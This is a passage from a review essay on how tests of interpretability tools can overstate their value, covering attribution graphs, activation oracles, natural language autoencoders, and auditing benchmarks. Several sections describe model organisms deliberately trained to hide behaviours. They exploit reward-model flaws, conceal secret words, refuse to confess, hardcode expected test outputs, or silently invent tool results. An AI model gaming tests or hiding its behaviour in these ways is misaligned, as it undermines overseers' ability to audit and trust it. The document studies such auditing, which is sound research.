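*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained to predict the rhyming word from a model's activations. Probes at the line break clearly outperformed those at later positions only in the largest Qwen3 model and the largest Llama-3 model. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in all 23 open models it examined, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering those models changed both the rhyme and the words before it. The results probably differ partly because the papers define and measure planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen argue, for example, that a probe can find information that the model never uses.

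In the most direct challenge, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, steering at the line break never changed the rhyme. It worked only at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme was due. When a model still had the whole line to write, a word injected at the line break usually became the first word of the line. This happened in 703 of 720 samples from one combination, and the rhyme at the end of the line was unaffected.

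These transcoders came without tools for making attribution graphs, so Jacopin had to search for features that promote rhyming words, which could easily miss a plan stored in some other form. Jacopin also ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that didn't depend on finding features, replacing the model's entire internal state at the line break with its state from a nearly identical poem that set up a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the original finding holds, not a refutation. Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models, and planning may well appear only in larger models.

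So the "rabbit" example can be sound for Haiku while many other models don't behave that way. Jacopin's results also show how much a developer's choices can affect a demonstration. In one combination, replacing the injected feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times. Even then, the probability of the injected word reached only about 0.9%, because the baseline was tiny. A developer who reported only one feature and one ratio could have made the same model look unresponsive or spectacular.

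### What "a quarter" says about the next prompt

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method succeeds on a quarter of prompts, which is the most useful number they give for a person with a new prompt. It happens to be the same success rate as that of the mediocre tool that had a 61% chance of producing at least three successes in twelve attempts. A reader who knows this rate will not mistake the case studies for typical results.

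The researchers say that their success rate is difficult to quantify, and they don't give the number of prompts behind it. They judged for themselves which results were "satisfying", after seeing the graphs, and another team might apply a stricter or looser standard. They also chose which prompts to try. If they favoured short prompts with a clear answer, the method would probably do worse on other people's prompts. Other users would also lack their practice. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, and that a trained user can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes. If failures take as long as successes, each satisfying result takes an expert four to eight hours.

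The three quarters of attempts that failed are probably not a random sample. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot explain why a model attended to one word rather than another. In a case study on antonyms, the researchers found that a crucial step seemed to work by changing where the model attended, and their graph missed it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs. Until then, a collection of successful graphs would have under-represented mechanisms that work by changing attention, even if the overall success rate was reported honestly.

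Without a baseline, the success rate is a limited measure of usefulness. Attribution graphs would add little if a simpler method gave satisfying insight on a fifth of the same prompts, and a lot if it gave none. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools such as probes may be enough to test a hypothesis once somebody has one. They argue that the hard part is thinking of the hypothesis, and that their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. The poem example supports them, since they expected improvisation and found planning. This is the best sort of evidence for the microscope argument, although it relies on the researchers' memory of what they expected. Outsiders could have checked those expectations if the researchers had written down their guesses before anyone opened a graph.

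The microscope comparison works well for discovery. A tool that fails on three prompts in four can still be worth having if its occasional findings are important and survive testing by other means. The comparison works less well for safety audits, where people need to know what a negative result means. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that a graph would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. A graph that shows no such mechanism would lower the auditor's estimate only to about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding nothing should reassure people only modestly.

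### How often papers count their failures

Few papers seem to give a failure rate, but the large reviews of explainable AI mostly counted other things. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* classified 312 papers that introduced a method. It found that a third had only anecdotal evidence, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, 22% had a user study, and about 5% had a user study with domain experts. The share relying on anecdotes alone was falling, and the reviewers concluded that practice was maturing. They took papers only from major conferences, so their count may overstate how well the wider field evaluates its methods.

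A score can be little better than an anecdote as evidence. The reviewers listed twelve properties of a good explanation, and 73 of the papers measured only one, most often coherence, or agreement with what people already believe. A coherence score measures whether an explanation looks right to people, so a tool can score high without describing the model correctly.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* has a similar finding about human studies. Its keyword search found 253 papers whose titles or abstracts suggested an evaluation with people. After removing 16 off-topic papers, the reviewers found that 109 of the remaining 237 had no human evaluation. Of the 128 that did, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation. The keyword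 search probably missed some human studies, but the reviewers note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share of papers with human evaluations to only 7%.

The closest thing to a count of disclosed failures comes from genomics, where biologists use explanation methods to find which parts of a DNA sequence a model relies on. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. They found that 86% used a single explanation method, nearly half judged the results by eye and 2.81% checked them in a laboratory. Most papers reported one to three successes and typically didn't report whether the researchers had looked at other cases or whether any had failed. Compared with these papers, Anthropic's paragraph about its success rate is unusual.

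One of the researchers checked the extraction on 100 papers and agreed with it 98% of the time. But the search terms were broad and included "attention mechanism", which can describe how a model is built as well as a way of explaining it. Some of the papers may therefore have mentioned an explanation only in passing, which would have given their authors less reason to report failures.

### Good examples from a method that mostly fails

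Zhou and colleagues also tested how much evidence a few good examples provide. They trained three genomic models to predict where five transcription factors, which are proteins that bind to particular short stretches of DNA, would bind. They then applied five explanation methods, which score how much each position in a sequence mattered to the prediction. A database of experimentally supported binding sites gave the correct locations for more than 88,000 sequences. For each sequence, the researchers took the stretch with the highest total score and measured its overlap with the true site, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

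For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding pattern, the median overlap exceeded 0.5 with every method on the model the researchers report in most detail. For GATA1 and MAX, the median was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, although the researchers had included MAX as an easy case. For SP1 and TBP, most sequences scored close to zero with all five methods. Even the two methods that agreed most had a rank correlation of only 0.373 across the sequences.

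The paper prints two figures made with the same method. In one, the scores peak exactly on the true site, and in the other they peak elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues report that the second result was far more common for most of the proteins. Even if the first result were rare, it would be easy to find an example. If only one SP1 sequence in a hundred gave a good match, the 1,808 with known sites would still supply about 18 successful figures to choose from.

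The explanation methods may not have been at fault for all of these scores. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and a model could predict binding from that composition without using the site. An accurate explanation would then highlight positions other than the site. Zhou and colleagues suspect that composition confounded the results. But when they masked the positions that each method ranked highest, the predictions for SP1 and TBP hardly fell, which suggests that the methods had also missed what the model was using.

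The Dallas example is stronger evidence than these figures because the Anthropic team changed the supposed cause and got a specific, predicted change in the output. A picture of scores peaking on a binding site may match the truth by coincidence, especially when a researcher can choose from thousands of pictures. If the genomics researchers had followed each chosen figure with a similar test, their one to three successes would be better evidence about those sequences, though not about the rest.

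### What happened after three earlier showcases

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, traced what happened to three families of explanation methods after promising demonstrations. Each time, developers presented the method in a simple setting, other researchers then found serious limits in broader tests, and later evaluations gave conflicting results about when the method could be trusted. Saliency maps are the earliest of the three. Adebayo and colleagues found that these heat maps often looked the same after they scrambled the network.

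The next example concerns attention weights. A model was given a short text in which John and Sandra travel to the garden, and was asked "Where is Sandra?" It put its greatest weight on "garden", which looks like an explanation of its answer. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that they could often shuffle such weights, or find very different ones, with little change in the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had altered weights one example at a time instead of training a complete alternative model, and that some of the data sets didn't need attention. In their own tests, the alternatives were less extreme, but they did not conclude that attention gives the one true explanation. Later studies reached different answers for different language tasks.

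The third history involves graph neural networks, which process data arranged as points and links, such as molecules. The 2019 GNNExplainer paper planted small shapes in random networks and checked whether its tool could find them. Later developers reused these artificial data sets or close variants. In 2022, another team found that simple baselines almost always beat the specialised tools on these data sets. One baseline was PageRank, which ranks points by their links and ignores the model being explained. The team also drew up a decision tree for choosing a method, but on a new data set the best method was one the tree never recommended. Different methods came out best in other comparisons.

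Chaszczewicz found the same sensitivity in studies with people. Two teams tested explanations on the same credit-card fraud problem with the same group of experts, but with slightly different set-ups. One found that explanations improved performance, and the other found no significant difference.

The three histories are also hand-picked. Chaszczewicz says that similar stories exist for other methods and gives examples, but did not count the methods that held up after their first demonstrations. The histories show that this kind of failure can follow a convincing showcase, but not how often it does.

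## Do tools that succeeded in their developers' tests help on other tasks?

Chaszczewicz's three histories took years, but a newer family of tools, which turn a model's activations into something a person can read, has gone through several rounds of testing in about a year. Activation oracles appeared in December 2025 and natural language autoencoders in May 2026, and both did well in their developers' own tests. Other researchers, and sometimes the developers themselves, have since tried these tools or older relatives such as SAEs on different models and questions. The tools sometimes helped to find behaviours deliberately trained into a model, though this depended heavily on the training. They did not help to find odd behaviours that nobody had trained in deliberately.

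### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by further training copies of the models they wanted to study. (Karvonen also led the later test that included the misread animation script.) They run the target model on some text and record its activations at one or more positions. They then write the oracle a prompt that contains a question, such as whether the text is positive, and one placeholder for each recorded activation. At each placeholder, they add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

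h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as the oracle's own activation. The oracle then generates an answer in ordinary words.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about what instructions a model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. All the activations came from the original models, not from fine-tuned ones, which have had further training on a narrower set of data.

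In the main tests, the oracles nevertheless answered questions about fine-tuned models. In one test, 20 "taboo" models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On models that secretly followed an encoded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. On models trained to give bad advice, such as risky financial tips, it tied with the best earlier tool. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier interpretability tool on all four tasks, and the best method of any kind on three.

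Karvonen and colleagues took these tasks from earlier papers, so they could not design them to suit the oracle. They wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and chose between them on separate validation prompts, which is good practice. But the choice of tasks wasn't neutral, since members of the team had co-written the earlier papers. The team also warned that the oracles often guess wrong and rarely express doubt, and that simple prompting did well at detecting when a model made up facts.

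*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which Karvonen co-wrote, notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. An analyst who already has the transcript would gain little from such an answer. The taboo test guards against this because the secret word never appears in the text.

### Natural language autoencoders

The question put to an oracle can suggest the answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a specific question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, reads an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone.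 Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where h is the activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction. An SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations, but from a list of features instead of English text. The Anthropic team's NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the reconstruction improved, so the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a wrong description can contain enough too. NLA descriptions do contain many false statements, such as a reference to a white jacket that appeared nowhere in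 the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false statements usually fit the general theme of the text, and that statements are more reliable when they recur at neighbouring positions. They advise reading for themes and checking anything important by another method.

Their case studies follow this advice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

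Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a model organism from a 2025 auditing game. This variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For instance, it put chocolate into recipes because its training data included an invented research paper reporting that reward models give higher scores for chocolate. An AI agent won the game if it discovered the motive behind these habits. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

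That win rate is probably higher than an auditor would get on a new model. The developers trained this NLA at a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a relevant feature. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth the developers used in their other evaluations, produced text that mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The developers also changed the automated grader to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, and adjusted it until it agreed with their own marking of 22 reports. They kept the comparison with the competing SAE fair in two respects, by freezing the grader before applying it to all the runs and by training the SAE at the same layer.

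### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (February 2026) used a much larger pool of model organisms. Each was a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or synthetic documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess by one of two methods. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

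An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. It ran 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as raw text. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

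White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internals, did worse. They helped most on models trained on synthetic documents with the weaker confession training, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models trained on example conversations with the same confession training, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger confession training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles were one of the two best white-box tools, and SAEs helped little on any type of model.

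The team had tuned its tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker confession training, which may partly explain why the gains disappeared on the others. It can't be the whole explanation, because half of those 12 had learned from example conversations, and the white-box tools barely helped on models trained that way.

A tool that helps little on average can still produce a success story. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With an SAE it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features for governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. But on the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. This model was also one of the 12 on which the team had tuned its tools.

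Agents sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents then asked the model ordinary coding questions. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might have used this evidence, so AuditBench measures how well a particular agent can use a tool rather than everything the tool reveals.

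### Hidden rules and honest explanations

If a model will reveal its hidden behaviour when asked in the right way, a tool may seem to help only because it prompts better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test in *Pando* to rule this out. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a copy might see ten fields describing a car, such as its brand, colour and horsepower, and decide whether to buy it by a rule that used only one to four of them. A third of the models also learned to state the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false reason based on irrelevant fields, and the rest learned to give no reason.

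An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, along with the output of at most one tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule behind them. Another model applied that guess to 90 new cases. The table shows the average percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Extra information for the agent | Model trained to give no reason | Model trained to give the true reason | Model trained to give a false reason |
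|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model gave its true reason, reading that reason worked best. When it didn't, the best tools were gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each field would shift the decision, and relevance patching, a more refined way to measure the same thing. These two tools added about 3 to 5 points. SAEs and circuit tracing, the approach behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable improvement.

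Zhong and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in each tool's scores was explained by whether a field belonged to the hidden rule. It was more than half for relevance patching, but about 2% at most for the SAE methods. The SAE features could show that the model had represented the car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

The null result for SAEs is fairly strong because the selection favoured the tools. The researchers tried 18 variants of their agent and reported the best from each family. They also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on the results. They reported that it tried 78 variants and discarded more than 45 ideas, including some that used SAE features. The final version was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching. However, Pando is an artificial test with a small model and neatly labelled fields, and its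 main comparison included neither activation oracles nor NLAs.

### The same behaviour trained seven ways

AuditBench suggested that a tool's success depends on how researchers train the model organism. But its models also differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours, which could have made some easier to catch. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that difference. They chose three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in up to seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. The main collection had 61 models, each with about a billion parameters.

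Most of the methods fine-tuned a finished model on conversations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, sometimes with unrelated data mixed in. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the answer pairs from the original training of OLMo, an open model, so the model learned the quirk along with its other preferences, as a real model might.

Szablewski and colleagues then applied activation oracles, steering (which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction) and two "lenses" (which translate activations into likely words). In most cases, a tool did much better on one version of a quirk than on another, even though the models behaved alike. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. The realistic method often produced quirks that were harder to find. Quirks were generally much harder still to find in a further 96 models,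 which had learned them by imitating another model. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

A developer's choice of model organism therefore partly determines the tool's score. Reporting only the best result from seven versions of the organism would inflate that score, much as reporting only the best of several settings does. Nobody has shown that developers do this, but even a developer who trains a single version by the usual method may have unknowingly chosen an unusually easy target.

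The training can also bias a test against the tools. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reran the activation-oracle and logit-lens tests on 19 of these models and found that some had lost general abilities. Two cake models expressed their false beliefs about equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, which reads an activation as if it were about to become the next word, worked better on models that had kept more of their abilities, and its success had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a general-knowledge test.

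Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that did less damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most, so some of Pando's disappointing results may reflect damaged models. But Wang and colleagues stress this link only for the logit lens, one of nine tools they ran on the Pando models, so it doesn't show that SAEs or circuit tracing would have done better. They also judged realism by how closely a model resembled the original in ability and style, whereas Szablewski and colleagues focused on how the quirk got into the training data, and a model can be realistic in one of these ways but not the other.

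### Behaviours that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools without using model organisms. They built CHIVE, an automated pipeline that found the animation-script error and thousands of other odd behaviours. It samples 30 answers to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. An AI agent then picks out unexpected behaviours and tests edits to the prompt that might change them. To test the tools, the researchers turned these edits into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They labelled a claim true if the edit had shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the shift was 15 points or less.

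After filtering, 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B remained. The researchers chose activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs as their tools because all three had succeeded in earlier auditing games. They scored each predictor by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
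|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and the NLA made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools did not help on Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba, either. The researchers varied the number of queries and the amount of text the tools could read. They also rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. The largest gain in the published sweep of settings was 0.004, so even a developer who reported only the best setting would have shown almost no improvement.

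The tools did change the predictors' answers, for better and worse. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. The NLA descriptions contained no evidence that Gemma represented which models can generate text, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25.

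In another case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc" when the user had not named anyone. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Because the NLA descriptions kept referring to famous streamers, the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32 and got the answer wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the NLA's output. The output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never linked them. Of 479 true claims, only three came with a description that explicitly stated the cause. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could read in the transcript. Adding them to its predictions raised the score by only 0.001.

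The same tools may do well in auditing games because narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces unrelated to the prompt. To find a taboo model's secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active as the model begins its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in this way.

### When developers report against their own tools

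All four CHIVE researchers had also worked on activation oracles, and three of them on NLAs. They knew how to use these tools well and had reason to want good results, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the null result. By contrast, when Nießl and colleagues swapped test designs in bioinformatics, they knew each method less well than its developers did.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), published negative results on SAEs in March 2025. It found that SAEs did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The team said it would give SAE research a lower priority.

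These reports show that developers' tests of their own tools can produce unfavorable results, but not how many other teams got a null result and left it unpublished. CHIVE was also a new product, and the finding that established tools failed on it made it more interesting. Developers whose only product is the failing tool have less to gain from reporting the failure.

### What the null result leaves open

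CHIVE's questions are only a stand-in for the ones auditors most want answered, such as whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, because nobody can check those answers directly. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for its performance on questions without them. This is reasonable to the extent that the two kinds of question overlap, but a tool could reveal a model's unspoken suspicions well and still predict the effect of an edit poorly.

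Because the predictors could only read activations, CHIVE also provides little evidence about tools that are mainly useful for changing them, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. No one knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the edits. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour. These models roughly matched Opus 4.8 working from the transcript alone but did not clearly beat it, so the tools may have had little room to help.

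Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. In CHIVE, the predictor is instead given a hypothesis and must judge whether it is true. To answer the objection that this doesn't test the recommended use, Karvonen and colleagues took four puzzles from the NLA paper, including the Russian replies and the planned rhymes. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes. For every combination of model and puzzle, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten tries.

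So the tool found little that a capable model could not have guessed. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, and the discovery about rhymes had been public since March 2025, so at least one of the models may have seen it in training. An auditor with three plausible guesses still has to find out which is right, and an NLA might help with that, though it did not in CHIVE.

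In November, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used tasks closer to real audits. Mossing had co-written the NLA paper, and Bazzani had trained the NLA that CHIVE used on Qwen3-8B, so developers again chose the tasks. One set covered things a model may recognise but cannot report: the age of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, and the native language of an essay writer. Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text, for almost all of 32 ways of asking.

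CHIVE did not find this kind of uplift over a transcript. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both were given only the text, so an auditor who wants to know a writer's native language would do better to use Claude. The NLA could still be useful for finding out what Qwen itself had recognised, which is often the more relevant question in an audit.

Another task was closer to CHIVE. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the NLA's description whether the mark had misled it. Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA by letting it read more layers and earlier positions, and by penalising false statements. Most of their scores rose, but the score on this task did not. They suggest that activations may contain little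 information about what a model would have done if the prompt had been different.

In the task most like a real audit, Qwen had to retrieve a fact or check a record with a broken tool, and it sometimes invented the result without saying so. NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen internally represented the passages as made up. The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this task to compare versions of the NLA. They also did not report how often a strong model would catch the same inventions from the transcript alone, so it is unknown how much the NLA would help an auditor.

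## How does task choice affect claims that one architecture is easier to interpret?

Researchers who find ordinary networks too hard to interpret sometimes change the architecture, meaning what a network's units are and how they connect, and then claim that people can understand the result more easily. To support the claim, they have to compare the new design with an ordinary network, but there is no agreed unit for ease of interpretation. So the developers usually choose the behaviours to compare, the method for tracing each behaviour to its causes, and the measure of which network is simpler. They also train the ordinary network that serves as the baseline.

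Each of these choices can inflate a result, just as the choice of tasks can when developers test a tool. Architecture claims are also harder to check. Anyone can run a published tool on a new prompt, but an outsider repeating an architecture comparison on new behaviours may have to train several networks, unless the developers release theirs.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that nearly all of their weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another, differ from zero. Each neuron therefore connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe small models they trained at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest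 to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. One of the main obstacles to interpreting a dense model is that a single neuron can contribute to many unrelated computations, and a neuron with few connections has less scope to do this.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build leading models this way. The case for using them therefore depends almost entirely on how much easier they are to interpret.

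They measured this by the size of circuits. In their definition, a circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect them. For each task, a pruning procedure looks for the smallest set of nodes that can do the task alone. Every node has a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current input. The procedure learns which switches to leave on by minimising

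task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of keeping a node. A final search finds how many nodes the circuit needs to reach a loss of 0.15. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer, so a model that always gave the right answer a probability of 86% would score 0.15. The researchers count the edges in each circuit and take the geometric mean across tasks.

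The researchers wrote the 20 tasks by hand. Each asks the model to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote, or closing a list with one bracket or two. When they compared a sparse and a dense model that were equally good at predicting ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller.

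The researchers retuned the pruning procedure for every combination of model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time, so the dense baseline got as much tuning as the new design. The gap held across the range of target losses they tried.

The choice of tasks is more open to doubt. In many of them, a single earlier keyword determines the answer, for example whether a line that began with "for" or "while" should continue with "in" or a colon. Two of the 20 are versions of the same problem. The training text included about 10 billion tokens of Python written in especially simple and repetitive idioms, which the researchers hoped would make interesting circuits easier to see in small models. The average also doesn't show how much the advantage varies between tasks, which matters to a reader with a new task. A 16-fold difference in geometric means could come from a 16-fold advantage on every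 task, or from a 256-fold advantage on half of them and none on the rest.

### Three circuits read by hand

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers also interpreted three circuits, spending about a day of work on each. They chose the tasks "for their apparent simplicity".

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

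The circuit for closing lists averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A later attention head then checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list sits inside another. This explanation predicts two mistakes. In a very long nested list, the average should fall until the model closes one bracket instead of two. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and cause the opposite mistake. The full model made both mistakes, and the researchers found that an attack exploiting this weakness also worked on dense models of similar ability.

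Choosing an easy example can't make a specific prediction come true, as with the Sacramento answer. These predictions also covered inputs outside the task the researchers used to derive their explanation, so they are stronger evidence than the size of the circuit.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. The researchers were less sure about it, and thought that both it and the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. Their confidence therefore fell as the tasks became harder, even among three that looked simple. They say that circuits for more complex tasks still contain nodes with several jobs, and that their measure does not fully capture what people mean by interpretable. In its announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI calls the task suite "hand-curated" and cautions that the approach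 may not extend to more capable systems.

### A replication on three language tasks

A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work with his own code and tasks. He trained sparse and dense models on short, simple English stories instead of Python. In the first task, a model had to continue a sentence about a named character with "he" or "she". In the second, the sentence had two characters, and the model had to pick "him" or "her" to match the first character. In the third, it had to decide whether a sentence should end in a full stop or a question mark.

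The main result mostly held. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. That task may have been somewhat unfair to the sparse models, since the fellow kept only sentences on which the dense model was already confident and correct. The sparse circuits also looked interpretable when he examined them.

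He then tested whether pruning had found what the models really did. He changed the first pronoun task so that the "right" continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model had learned this rule, because it makes no sense. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The nonsense task was harder to fit, since the genuine one needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 nodes is still very few.

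Pruning can do this because choosing which nodes to keep is a way of fitting the data. There are more than 10⁷⁸ ways to choose 30 nodes from 5,000, and a well-directed search can find a combination that performs the task even if the intact network never uses those nodes together. This is the same problem as picking successes from a large pool, except that an algorithm picks them.

The fellow found smaller signs of the same problem in circuits for real tasks. In one model, an attention head attended strongly to the character's name. In the pruned version, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names. Another node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would have misdescribed both the head and the node.

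In the most worrying test, which used the task with two characters, the fellow pruned on sentences in which the characters had opposite genders. A circuit can succeed on these by finding the first character's gender, as it should, or by choosing the opposite of the second character's gender. The two rules give different answers only on sentences where the characters have the same gender. The full model completed 81% of those correctly, so it must mostly have used something like the first rule.

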